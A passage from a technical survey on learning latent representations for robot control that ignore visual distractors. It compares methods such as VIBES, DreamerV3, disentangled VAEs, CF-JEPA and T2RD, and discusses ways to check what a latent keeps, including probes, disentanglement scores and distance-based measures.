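The *Distracting Control Suite* adds natural videos behind a simulated robot, changes the robot's colour and moves the camera. Freed and colleagues used its easiest setting on six tasks, with all three disturbances at once. They trained with four videos and tested with four others. The table gives the return (total reward per episode) after 500,000 steps, averaged over the tasks and five training runs per method.

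| Method | What shapes the latent | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | Rewards, next latents and the adversary | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | Rewards and next latents | 606 |
| HRSSM | Masked images and a bisimulation loss | 599 |
| VIBES with reconstruction | Images, rewards and next latents | 417 |
| DreamerV3-12M | Images, rewards and next latents | 277 |
| DBC | Bisimulation distances | 68 |

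The ablations suggest where VIBES's advantage of 424 over DreamerV3 comes from. VIBES's architecture with a reconstruction objective scores 140 more than DreamerV3, so that part of the advantage has little to do with bisimulation. Removing reconstruction adds 189, the largest gain, and the adversary adds the final 95. Removing reconstruction didn't improve the average score on every task. On a walking task, the version with reconstruction averaged 639, compared with 574 for VIBES, although the difference was not statistically significant.

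Without the adversary, the encoder can raise the objective by making the next latent easy to predict, even if that means dropping useful information. Freed and colleagues argue that this matters little when the task is deterministic and the images show everything relevant. Then the history determines the encoder's output apart from its fixed noise, so the adversary's best score is a constant. The adversary should matter more when a distractor or a low-resolution image hides part of the robot.

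More than half of VIBES's average lead over HRSSM comes from one task, *Reacher-easy*, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a randomly placed target. VIBES scored 930 on it and HRSSM 598. The lead is statistically significant across all tasks together, but *Reacher-easy* is the only individual task with a significant difference. Freed and colleagues suspect that many methods concentrate on what the robot controls and therefore represent the target poorly. VIBES needs the target's position to predict the reward. It scored 925 on this task even without the adversary, so reward prediction and the bottleneck seem to be enough here.

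DBC's score of 68 is harder to interpret. Freed and colleagues attribute it to DBC's mismatched distances, which fits the earlier analysis by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong. But the suite also changes the robot's colour and the camera angle, which DBC's original video experiments did not. The score also seems to come from Freed and colleagues' own run of DBC, and better tuning might improve it. The score is good evidence against using DBC unchanged in such conditions, but weaker evidence against bisimulation metrics in general, since HRSSM also uses a bisimulation loss.

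### When a reconstruction model does as well

Averaged over six training runs, DreamerV3 did at least as well as VIBES on *Realistic ManiSkill*, where a simulated robot arm works in front of photographed indoor scenes.

| Method | Learned parameters | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3-12M | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 million | 509 | 365 |
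| DreamerV3-1M | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |

The larger DreamerV3 has a higher average than VIBES on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. Freed and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the methods are equally good, since six runs may be too few to detect a real difference.

An encoder evidently does not have to discard distractors, such as the background, for the policy to be robust to them. In a nearest-neighbour test by Freed and colleagues, DreamerV3-12M's latents still grouped images strongly by scene, yet its policy turns the faucet as well as any other. A policy can learn to ignore parts of its latent as long as the relevant parts are also there.

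Keeping the background is fairly easy in Realistic ManiSkill because each scene stays still throughout an episode, so the world model has no background movement to predict. Training and testing also use the same 88 scenes, so the results don't measure performance on new backgrounds. In the Distracting Control Suite, where the videos move and the test videos are new, DreamerV3-12M fell far behind. Freed and colleagues did not test whether a much larger reconstruction model could catch up there.

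In the ManiSkill experiments, discarding the background seems mainly to have saved resources. VIBES used less than a third as many parameters as DreamerV3-12M, and 1.9 million of its 3.3 million parameters belong to the adversary, which is used only in training. VIBES also learned from about 100,000 simulator interactions, compared with 203,000 for DreamerV3. But the comparison includes no reconstruction model of VIBES's size. DreamerV3-1M is nearly five times smaller, so its poor results don't show how well a reconstruction model as large as VIBES would do.

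Removing the adversary had no significant effect on lifting the cube. On the faucet task, two of the six runs without it failed to learn, which explains the low average. Freed and colleagues think the adversary gives the encoder a useful signal early in training, even if it contributes little by the end.

VIBES also works on inputs other than images. Freed and colleagues trained a simulated 100-link swimmer on 401 measurements of its joints, movement and target. VIBES learned faster and reached higher returns than both DreamerV3 and the version with reconstruction. Methods that rely on cropping or masking images can't be applied directly to such data.

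An encoder that keeps only what affects one reward may discard information that a new task requires. In the DBC paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal bisimulation latent can serve a new reward if everything that influences the new reward also influenced the old one. In their experiments, an encoder trained for walking also worked for standing and running without further training. They expect it to fail for picking up objects, because objects had no effect on the walking reward and the encoder will have discarded them. VIBES has the same limitation and has to relearn its latents when the reward changes, whereas a reconstruction model may already contain the information the new task requires.

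Discarded information can also matter within the original task. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that losing it could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the robot did not meet in training. For example, if objects on the floor never tripped a walking robot during training, its encoder may discard information about them, and the policy then cannot avoid the first one that gets in its way.

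## Can relevant and irrelevant factors be put in separate parts of the latent space?

An encoder could store a factor such as colour in its own coordinates instead of discarding it, since a later task may need it. A policy that has to pick up any mug could then ignore those coordinates, and a search for mugs that are harder to pick up could hold them fixed and vary only the shape. *Disentanglement* is the degree to which separate parts of a latent correspond to separate factors.

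### Independent coordinates from images alone

The best-known method, β-VAE, tries to achieve this with unlabelled images. Like DRAG, it uses a variational autoencoder, in which q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over latents for an image x and p(z) is the standard normal, whose coordinates are independent. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) gives the objective that training maximises:

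E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the image well. The second penalizes the encoder for passing on information about the image, and β (beta) sets the weight of this penalty. With β = 1 this is an ordinary variational autoencoder, and β-VAE usually sets β higher. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that raising β worsens the reconstruction but makes the coordinates more independent of each other for a given image.

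A coordinate that ignores the image adds no KL penalty, because its distribution is exactly the standard normal. A coordinate that records a factor to within a standard deviation of 0.1 adds an average penalty of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, provided its values over all images still follow a standard normal. With β = 4 the penalty rises to 9.2, so recording the factor lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 9.2.

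Whether the latent code keeps a factor therefore depends on how many pixels the factor changes, not on whether the task needs it. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that some β-VAEs trained with β = 4 failed to model the rotation of a cube. Their decoders drew a cylinder of the right colour in the right place. A robot needs the rotation to line up its gripper's fingers, but it doesn't need the colour. A handle gap that changes 120 pixels is at similar risk of being lost, while paint that covers 2,000 pixels will probably be kept.

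### Why images can't settle the axes

Suppose mugs differ in two independent factors, shape s and colour c, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (s + c) / √2

v = (s − c) / √2

The new coordinates u and v each have a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Since they are jointly normal, they are independent standard normals, like shape and colour. But changing the shape by one unit changes both u and v by 0.71, and changing the colour by one unit changes one of them by 0.71 and the other by −0.71.

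A decoder that receives u and v can rotate them back to s and c and draw the same mug. It produces the same images with the same probabilities. Someone who has only the images can't tell whether the mugs vary in shape and colour or in u and v.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every factor into every new coordinate while leaving the distribution unchanged. This includes uniform distributions, where a rotation that mixed the factors would change the distribution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not remove the ambiguity. A method can still separate the factors, but only if it favours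 some solutions over others and the real factors happen to match that preference.

β-VAE has such a preference because its encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately. Suppose a good reconstruction needs the shape to within 0.1 but the colour only to within 0.5. On separate axes, the information costs ln 10 + ln 2, or about 3.0. On the mixed axes, noise in either coordinate affects the shape, so both need a precision of 0.1 and the cost is 4.6. The objective then favours separate axes. But if both factors need the same precision, the two costs are equal and nothing favours either description.

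In practice, whether a model separates the factors seems to depend heavily on luck. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six regularization strengths with 50 random seeds on seven data sets. They found that the seed and the regularization strength mattered more than the method. They also found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors.

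Mixing the axes by a rotation doesn't change which mugs a Wasserstein ball contains, because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged. Mixed axes become a problem when someone treats the coordinates differently. If an engineer fixes v, believing it represents colour, the adversary can still move u, and every step in u changes both shape and colour. Even perfectly separate coordinates wouldn't be enough, because nothing in β-VAE labels one of them as colour or as irrelevant.

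### Pairs that share some factors

Pairs of images can resolve the ambiguity. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs that share some factors, while the other factors take new random values in the second image, and nobody has to label which factors changed.

Two mugs have the same shape, s = 0, but different colours, c = 1 and c = −1. Only the colour coordinate differs on separate axes, whereas both u and v differ on the mixed axes. If the encoder must give both mugs the same value in one coordinate, separate axes already meet the requirement because the shape is the same. On the mixed axes, averaging u sets it to 0 for both mugs, and the decoder then produces shapes of −0.5 and 0.5 and colours of 0.5 and −0.5. Both shapes are wrong and the colour difference has halved, so the mixed axes now give a higher reconstruction error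 than the separate axes.

The method, Ada-GVAE, applies this idea without needing the number of changed factors as an input. It encodes each image as a distribution over the latent space and uses the KL divergence to measure how far apart the two distributions are in each coordinate. A coordinate counts as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest divergences. For example, if the divergences are 0.1, 0.2 and 6, the midpoint is 3.05, so the first two coordinates are shared. Ada-GVAE replaces the two encodings of each shared coordinate with an average, then trains on the β-VAE objective for both images.

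According to the accompanying theorem, any model that fits unlimited pairs must recover the true factors, apart from their order and a rescaling of each. The theorem assumes that the number of changed factors is known and fixed, that each image determines its factors, and that the sets of shared factors in different pairs can overlap in any single factor. Locatello, Poole and colleagues experimented with over 15,000 models on five data sets, one of them photographs of a real robot, and found that such pairs were enough to learn disentangled latents reliably.

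The overlap condition matters for robots. Nearby video frames are easy to pair and share most factors, but these pairs can't separate a mug's shape from the wall's colour. Both stay constant throughout an episode, so every pair shares both, and a representation that mixed them would be constant too. Separating them requires pairs from different episodes, such as the same mug in front of two walls of different colours. A simulator can produce these easily, but a collection of ordinary robot recordings may contain few.

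*ManiVID-3D* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to form pairs for a different nuisance factor, camera position. Each pair shows the same moment from one fixed and one randomly placed camera. One loss makes the first part of the latent similar for both views, a second makes the other part distinguish them, and a third discourages overlap between the parts. The policy receives only the first part. The paper reports a success rate 40.6% higher than that of earlier methods across ten simulated manipulation tasks with random viewpoints. This must be an average over those methods, because the strongest one succeeded 88.9% of the time.

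### Disentangled latents in robot learning

*DARLA* (2017) was an early attempt to use β-VAE for robots. It trains the encoder on images, then trains a policy on the latents, then uses that policy, without further training, in a setting that looks different. If colour has its own coordinate and the policy gives it no weight, a new colour should not affect the policy's actions. The impossibility result, which came a year later, implies that DARLA depends on β-VAE's inductive biases happening to suit the robot's environment.

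Separate axes are also less necessary when colours vary in training. The first layer of a policy network can add u and v to recover the shape, and training will favour this if colour doesn't affect the reward. Separation should matter more for colours outside the training range.

Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, address that case with ALDA (Associative Latent DisentAnglement). For imitation learning, their encoder outputs 20 numbers, each with its own list of 20 learned values. Before the policy acts, ALDA moves each number to the nearest value on its list. Training minimises the reconstruction error and the distance between the encoder's outputs and the listed values, with strong penalties on the network's weights to limit how much it can encode. An unfamiliar colour should then become the nearest familiar one, while the numbers for position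 stay the same.

They trained a real robot arm on 200 demonstrations of picking up a red cube and made 20 attempts in each test condition. The comparison methods were Diffusion Policy, which generates actions with a diffusion model, and ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Condition | ALDA | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80 | 80 | 80 |
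| Overhead lights on | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| Flashlight from the left | 70 | 0 | 55 |
| Flashlight from the middle or right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distracting objects | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey cube | 30 | 0 | 0 |

ALDA clearly helps, but disentanglement may not be the reason. Here ALDA adds both reconstruction and the lists of values to Diffusion Policy, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. All the demonstrations used a red cube, so the encoder can't have learned a colour coordinate from cubes of different colours. The successes with the grey cube may come mainly from forcing unfamiliar latents back to familiar values.

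Changing the table's colour in simulation made performance collapse almost completely. Batra and Sukhatme suspect that the encoder had merged the colours of the table and the object because the two colours had not varied independently in training. Randomising the table's colour during training reduced the problem.

Moving every coordinate to a familiar value is also risky for relevant factors. If a mug's handle is narrower than any in training, ALDA may give the policy the latent of the narrowest handle seen in training, and the robot will try a grip that does not fit. The correction suits colour because a change in colour does not change the right action, but ALDA does not restrict the correction to such factors.

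### Splitting by reward

A split can use signals from the task instead of relying on independence. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), a 2021 method, trains two world models side by side. According to *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026), the two models reconstruct the image together, while an adversarial loss trains one of them so that a small network can't predict the reward from its latents. Information that helps predict the reward therefore has to go into the other model, which the policy uses.

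Suppose a robot earns a reward for touching a target while a television plays behind it. The television programme doesn't help predict the reward, so it can go into the irrelevant model, but the adversarial loss keeps the target's position out of that model because it does help. As with bisimulation, the signal disappears when rewards are rare. If the robot has never touched the target, the adversarial loss permits any split of these factors between the two models.

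TIA also has to model the television to reconstruct it. Islam and Huber criticise the second world model for adding complexity and training time.

### Splitting by what the robot controls

Robots always know their own actions, even when they receive no reward. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, use this to split a latent of 192 numbers into a controllable part of 128 and an uncontrollable part of 64. Their world model is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts the latent of the next image instead of its pixels. Training minimises

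forward prediction + α · inverse dynamics + adversarial dynamics + 0.09 · spread

The forward loss uses two predictors. One predicts the next controllable part from the current controllable part and the action, and the other predicts the next uncontrollable part without the action. The inverse dynamics loss makes the action recoverable from the controllable part, as in the repaired version of DBC. The adversarial loss penalises the uncontrollable part if a network can recover the action from it. The last term spreads the latents out to prevent collapse.

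This approach assumes the exogenous block model, with every distractor in the part of the state that the robot can't affect. Byrd and colleagues tested it with coloured rectangles that moved along the edges of the image during both training and testing. They built on LeWM, which has no inverse dynamics loss. SMWM has one but applies it to the whole latent. The table shows the share of goals reached.

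| Task and number of rectangles | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (a thin two-jointed arm), 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT (pushing a block), 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| TwoRoom (navigation), 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| PushT, 64 | – | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| TwoRoom, 32 | – | 0.46 | 0.82 |

With two rectangles, predicting actions accounts for nearly all the benefit on PushT and TwoRoom. The split adds a clear advantage on Reacher, where the arm covers few pixels, and on PushT and TwoRoom when there are many more rectangles. On a fourth task, moving a cube, SMWM and CF-JEPA performed similarly even with 128 rectangles. But that task is a weak test of perception, because success didn't fall even when Byrd and colleagues hid the whole scene during control.

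The split hurts performance when there is nothing to separate. Without rectangles, CF-JEPA's success rate was 0.61 on Reacher and 0.78 on PushT, compared with 0.86 and 0.96 for LeWM. Surprisingly, CF-JEPA did better on PushT with two rectangles than with none. Byrd and colleagues think this is because the spread term forces the model to fill both parts. Since PushT without rectangles contains nothing uncontrollable, useful information would end up in the part that the planner doesn't use. In support of this, they found that the controllable part held more information about the block's position and angle after training with rectangles. The model trained with rectangles also kept its success rate of 0.87 when the rectangles were removed.

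TaskSense applies a similar signal before the encoder. It divides a 64 × 64 image into an 8 × 8 grid and uses the previous latent to assign each cell an attention value, which determines how much of the cell reaches the encoder. A DreamerV3-style world model then reconstructs only the attended image. One additional loss penalises the average amount of attention, and an opposing loss requires a network to recover the robot's last action from the encoded images. Without the second loss, the model would minimise its loss by attending to nothing.

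Islam and Huber compared TaskSense with DreamerV3 on six simulated control tasks. When a new photograph appeared in the background at every step, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 397. Most of the gain came from three walking and running tasks, and both methods did very badly on two others. With a plain background, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 777. The gap was larger on *Walker Run*, where TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 724, though Islam and Huber regard their method as matching DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds. Discarding parts of the image evidently hurt performance somewhat when the background wasn't distracting.

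### Controllable does not mean relevant

A robot arm that has to touch a marked spot on a table can't move the spot, but its reward depends on where the spot is. The spot's position g stays the same whatever the arm does (g′ = g), so a split based strictly on controllability puts it with the distractors. If the spot is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a policy that receives only the controllable part will choose the wrong side half the time.

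Inverse dynamics doesn't solve this, because the arm's movement alone is enough to predict the action. In CF-JEPA, training on recordings of an expert could even make the problem worse. The expert moves towards the spot, so the spot's position helps to predict the action. The adversarial loss could then remove that position from the uncontrollable part too.

The CF-JEPA experiments don't expose the problem because the planner receives an image of the finished task. On Reacher, that image shows the arm already in the desired pose, and the planner compares controllable parts. None of the six TaskSense tasks has a separate target either. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat action-predictive and task-relevant features as the same, and that attention may go to the wrong features when the two differ. VIBES avoids the problem by requiring the latent to predict the reward.

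A factor can also be controllable but irrelevant to the task. For example, an arm's shadow is controllable because it moves with the arm, but it is irrelevant if the camera also shows the arm.

Denoised MDPs, a 2022 method by Wang, Du and colleagues, combines controllability with reward. It sorts information into four types, according to whether the robot can control it and whether it affects the reward. The policy uses a part x that is both controllable and relevant to the reward. A second part y evolves independently of x and the robot's actions, and the model splits the reward into a sum:

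reward = r₁(x) + r₂(y)

A third part holds information that doesn't affect the reward. Training penalizes information in x more heavily than information in the other parts, so x keeps only what the other parts can't explain.

The sum determines which uncontrollable factors the policy can safely ignore. Suppose a higher electricity price lowers the robot's reward by the same amount whatever the robot does. The price affects the reward but not the choice of action, so it can go into y. TIA would keep the price because it helps predict the reward.

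The target, however, has to share x with the arm, even though the arm can't move it, because the reward can't be split into a function of the arm's position plus a function of the target's. Let the arm's position p and the target's position g each be 0 or 1, and let the reward be −|p − g|. If the reward could be split this way, the rewards at (p, g) = (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have the same total as those at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the totals are 0 and −2.

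This is a better criterion than controllability alone. An uncontrollable factor is safe to drop if it doesn't influence anything the robot controls and its effect on the reward doesn't depend on what the robot does. A person working beside the robot usually doesn't meet both conditions. Byrd and colleagues note that CF-JEPA's assumption excludes this case. They also point out that Denoised MDPs, like TIA, still reconstruct the image.

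### Swapping content between altered views

The designer can also define the irrelevant factors by altering them. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called T2RD, which alters each training image by blending in a photograph of another scene or applying a random filter that changes colours and textures. The encoder then gives each version 100 numbers for *content* and 100 for *style*, and passes only the content numbers to the policy.

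Three losses shape the split:

- The content of the original and altered images must match.
- The altered image's content and the original's style must together reconstruct the encoder's full output for the original.
- The altered image's content and the robot's action must predict the content of the next original image.

If a filter turns a red mug green, any green in the content will conflict with the red in the original image's style and increase the reconstruction error, so the colour belongs in the style. These losses don't stop the encoder from also storing the mug's shape in the style, but training the policy encourages the encoder to keep the shape in the content too.

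Wang and colleagues give an agent's shadow as an example of irrelevant content, which the third loss is meant to remove. But the loss probably doesn't remove shadows, because a shadow follows from the agent's position and action and so is about as predictable as the agent itself. The loss should be better at removing things that move unpredictably.

The four assumptions put some factors in different places. The table shows where each factor should go if a method's loss works as intended.

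| Factor | TIA | CF-JEPA | Denoised MDPs | T2RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the arm | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Video in the background | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Position of a target | Kept | Set aside | Kept | Kept |
| Shadow of the arm | Kept | Kept | Set aside | Kept |
| Colour, if the task is to take the red mug | Kept | Set aside | Kept | Set aside |

TIA keeps the shadow because it shows where the arm is, which helps predict the reward. T2RD keeps the target because neither alteration moves it, but loses the red mug's colour because one alteration changes that colour. Training the policy may preserve some of the colour information, although the first loss tends to remove it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for robots that navigate by ground texture.

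T2RD was trained in one fixed setting and tested with new colours and backgrounds. It had the best score in 9 of 15 tests on simulated control tasks. With the hardest video backgrounds, it scored 725 on balancing a pole, compared with 544 for the next best method. On walking with the same backgrounds, it scored only 444, while a method that learns to mask irrelevant pixels scored 739. On inserting a peg into a box with a simulated arm, its average return was 157, compared with 100 for the next best method.

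Much of this comes from the alterations. On a task where a finger spins an object, the earlier method SVEA improved from 335 to 650 when Wang and colleagues gave it the same mix of alterations, while T2RD scored 833. The swap seems to explain part of the remaining gap, since T2RD fell to 676 when it reconstructed each original from its own content. On the peg task, removing the reconstruction loss reduced the average return from 157 to 135, which left well over half of T2RD's lead there.

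## How can one check what a latent space has kept and discarded?

Researchers may design a loss to put handle width and colour in different parts of a latent, but a low loss doesn't prove that the separation worked. A probe can show that the latent contains a factor such as handle width, and distances between latents can show how much weight the factor has. Only a test that involves the policy can show whether the factor affects what the robot does.

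### Looking at decoded latents

The quickest check is to move a latent a short way, decode it and see what has changed. If the decoded mug has a narrower handle, the latent must contain information about handle width that the decoder can use. Ren and Majumdar judged by eye, from pictures of this kind, that DRAGEN's search had shifted from colour to the landmark's size and position.

An unchanged handle is much weaker evidence than a changed one. The encoder may have discarded the width, but the step may also have gone in another direction, or the decoder may be unable to draw such a small detail. A 128-dimensional space has too many directions to check them all. People also notice a new colour far more easily than a handle gap that has shrunk by two millimetres, so measuring the gap on the decoded mesh is more reliable than looking.

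Methods such as DBC and VIBES have no decoder, but researchers can train one afterwards on the frozen latents. Its pictures may understate what the latents contain. In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model on top of a frozen image network to predict how video frames change, and added an auxiliary decoder that turns the predictions into pictures. They point out that the network's features leave out fine details of appearance. The pictures would therefore be imprecise even if the model predicted the motion perfectly.

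### What a probe can settle

To test whether a latent space has kept handle width, one encodes many mugs whose handle widths are known, trains a probe to predict the width from the latents of some of them, and measures its error on the rest. A low error shows that the latents contain the width in a form that a probe of that size can extract. A high error is weaker evidence that the width was discarded, because a larger probe might succeed.

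The test needs controls. If all the red mugs have narrow handles, a probe can predict the width from the colour, so the two factors have to vary independently. A longer latent also gives a probe more numbers to predict from, so Yang and colleagues reduced every code to 128 numbers before fitting a linear probe. They reported the probe's error relative to the variance of the target, so a value of 1 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. They also estimated how much information a code contains, and checked those estimates by shuffling the codes and targets, which should bring the estimate down to about zero. The same control works for a probe.

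Even a well-controlled probe settles little about the policy. Suppose a latent has one coordinate s for shape and another c for colour, and the policy moves the gripper by

action = 2s + 0 · c

A probe may recover a mug's colour perfectly from the latent space even though repainting the mug never changes the robot's action. This can happen because the probe is trained to find any combination of latent coordinates that predicts colour, while policy training favours combinations that raise the reward. For the same reason, a probe that recovers the width of the mug's handle shows only that the policy could use this information.

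A linear probe also cannot measure how much a factor contributes to distances. In the earlier example with four mugs, repainting a mug moved its latent 1 unit in one layout and 30 units in the other. That makes a large difference to a Wasserstein ball, but a linear probe recovers colour perfectly from both layouts, because it can multiply a coordinate by any number.

### Scores for disentanglement

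A disentanglement score summarises how a list of known factors is spread over the coordinates of a latent. The *mutual information gap* (MIG) compares the two coordinates that contain the most information about each factor:

MIG = average over factors k of (I₁ − I₂) / H(k)

I₁ is the largest mutual information between factor k and any single coordinate, I₂ is the second largest, and H(k) is the factor's entropy, which is the most information any coordinate could contain about it.

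*DCI* stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts from models that predict each factor from the whole latent and records how important each coordinate is to each prediction. The disentanglement score of coordinate i is

D_i = 1 − H(p_i) / log K

where K is the number of factors and p_i describes how the importance of coordinate i is divided among them. The overall score is an average that gives important coordinates more weight.

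Suppose mugs come in two shapes and two colours, with all four combinations equally common. An encoder that stores shape and colour in separate coordinates scores 1 on both MIG and DCI. If it instead stores their sum and difference, each coordinate contains half a bit about shape and half a bit about colour, so both scores are 0. The measures disagree when two coordinates store identical copies of the shape. MIG then gives shape a gap of 0, while DCI gives both coordinates a perfect score because each contains only shape information.

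Neither formula includes a cost or a reward, so swapping the labels "shape" and "colour" would leave both scores unchanged. A perfect score therefore doesn't identify the coordinates that matter for grasping. Both measures also require known factors. Yang and colleagues compute their scores from seven known quantities that describe the gripper's movement and opening, although they call the scores label-free because their model trains without labels.

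GDLAM learns *latent actions*, codes inferred from two consecutive video frames to describe what changed between them. It divides each code into four groups of 32 numbers. GDLAM had a MIG of 0.68 and a DCI score of 0.88, while five other models had MIGs of 0.28 to 0.37 and DCI scores of 0.49 to 0.60. Part of this lead may come from the scoring, which treated the entire code of each other model as one group, because a single group that has to describe all seven quantities can hardly score well for separating them.

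### Changing one part and measuring the leak

Two groups can be uncorrelated in a dataset and still not be separable, so Yang and colleagues also perturbed one group at a time and measured how every group responded. The *diagonal response* is the change in the group they meant to change, and *leakage* is the average change in the others. They also used R² to measure how well the other groups predict each group. An R² of 0 means the prediction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect.

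| | GDLAM | Five other models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal response | 0.91 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Leakage | 0.05 | 0.24–0.35 |
| Predictability from other groups (R²) | 0.14 | 0.47–0.58 |

GDLAM's leakage is about five to seven times lower than the other models', although the paper describes the difference as an order of magnitude. The other models have no groups, so the researchers split each code in half, and nothing in those models' training had kept the halves separate. The ablations of GDLAM are a fairer comparison. Leakage rose to 0.19 without the loss that pushes the groups in different directions, and to 0.22 when all the groups shared one bottleneck. The estimated information about the robot's actions fell only from 1.22 bits to 1.14 and 1.10, respectively. GDLAM's training and structure therefore seem to separate the groups without losing useful information.

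One can't tell from low leakage what each group represents, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups need not match any concept a person would recognise. For a mug, one can add a measurement with a clear meaning by replacing the part of the latent that should hold colour with the same part from another mug, decoding the result and measuring the handle's gap. If the gap changes from 25 to 28 millimetres, and the gaps in the dataset range from 10 to 40, the leakage from colour into shape is a tenth of the full range.

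Robot policies pretrained with GDLAM's codes succeeded on 66.7% of trials in the simulated benchmark SIMPLER. That was 9.4 percentage points more than policies pretrained with the codes of MVP-LAM, which had the best separation among the other models. But GDLAM's codes also contained the most information about the robot's actions, so this comparison can't show that the separation caused the improvement.

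### Distances between latents

A search through a latent space depends on which environments lie close together. Freed and colleagues measured this closeness on Realistic ManiSkill, where each episode takes place in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. For each of six training runs, they encoded 5,000 frames from 50 episodes and found each frame's five nearest neighbours. They rescaled each coordinate by its variance and excluded neighbours from the same episode, since those would be nearly identical.

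With VIBES, 8.0% of neighbours on Lift Cube had the same background as the query frame, compared with 40.9% for DreamerV3-12M, which reconstructs images. On Turn Faucet, the shares were 5.6% and 41.0%. If an encoder's latents didn't depend on the background, the share would be about 1/88, or 1.1%.

DreamerV3's figures are probably close to the maximum. If each episode draws its scene at random, the chance that none of the other 49 episodes shares a given episode's scene is (87/88)⁴⁹, or about 57%. Frames from such an episode can't have a neighbour with the same background, so even an encoder that sorted images purely by background would score only about 43%. By this measure, DreamerV3's latents are organised almost entirely by scene. VIBES's 8.0% is nearly a fifth of the maximum, so VIBES has greatly reduced the influence of the background but not removed it.

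DreamerV3's returns on these tasks showed that a policy can work with such latents. However, these latents would be poor for finding situations that are similar for the task, because most neighbours would share a background rather than the position of the gripper and cube.

Inspecting a latent's neighbours can also reveal structure that nobody thought to test for. On *Reacher-easy*, Freed and colleagues inspected the neighbours of 20 latents from VIBES. The neighbours had different backgrounds but matching arm poses relative to the target, sometimes with the arm and target rotated together about the centre. Because the same joint movements work after such a rotation, a probe for the arm's absolute angle might do badly even though the encoder has kept everything the policy needs.

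Luo and colleagues turned distances into a score, the *denoising factor*. It requires a simulator that can show the same task-relevant state with different noise. Pos is the average distance between the latents of two such observations, while Neg is the average distance between the latents of two observations drawn at random:

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If new noise moves a latent by 1 unit on average and random pairs lie 9 units apart, DF is 8/10, or 0.8. If both distances are 5 units, DF is 0. An ideal encoder scores 1 because changing the noise doesn't move its latents. Scaling up every latent doesn't change DF.

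A score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the encoder has kept everything relevant. If the encoder records the arm's position but drops the target's, new noise still doesn't change the latent, and random pairs still differ because the arm has moved. Pos is 0 and Neg is positive, so DF is 1, even though the latent doesn't contain the position the robot needs to reach. The score should therefore be reported with a probe for each relevant factor. The score also depends on which states the policy visits, and Luo and colleagues warn that a policy that keeps returning to similar states under different noise can inflate it.

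### Return with unfamiliar distractors

A policy's return with new distractors measures what users of a robot care about, but it doesn't show why the policy did well or badly. A high return may mean that the encoder discarded the distractor or that the policy ignored it. A low return may mean that the policy never learned the task well. One therefore also needs the return with familiar distractors, and a baseline with no special protection against distractors.

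Luo and colleagues made such comparisons for five methods that train an encoder to match a behavioural distance. These were DBC, a version of it with bounded latents (DBC-normed), MICo, SimSR and the related method RAP. The baselines were SAC and DeepMDP, neither of which uses such a distance. The study covers 370 task configurations:

- 200 combine 20 tasks with ten levels of random noise. The observations are lists of measurements, to which the noise adds irrelevant numbers.
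- 84 combine 14 camera-based tasks with six backgrounds: a plain one, still images and videos in grey or in colour, and random noise in every pixel.
- 56 test the same 14 camera-based tasks on backgrounds that differ from those in training, for the four kinds of image and video.
- 30 combine six of the measurement-based tasks with five levels of noise, after a random matrix has mixed the measurements and the noise together.

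Each method had 12 training runs per measurement-based configuration and five per camera-based one. SimSR did best on most measurement-based tasks, and RAP did best on most camera-based ones. SAC and DeepMDP did well on both kinds of task, while DBC consistently did worst.

Grey background videos are the usual test for these methods, but success on them is little evidence that a metric loss helps. Even SAC, which has no metric loss, lost only slightly in return when the test videos differed from the training videos. New colour videos caused larger drops, and every method struggled when trained with one still image as the background and tested with another. Luo and colleagues suggest that a background that never changes in training gives a method too little variation to learn from. Random noise in every pixel was the hardest background, even when it had the same distribution in training and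 testing.

### Does the metric loss itself remove noise?

Methods such as DBC train their encoders with several losses at once, so one can't tell from the return or the denoising factor which loss removed the noise. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second encoder alongside a SAC agent. The agent used its own encoder to act and collect data, and the second encoder learned from the same data without affecting the agent's behaviour. In this *isolated setting*, they could train the second encoder with the metric loss alone. When a metric required a model of the next latent, they trained that model separately and didn't let its errors change the encoder.

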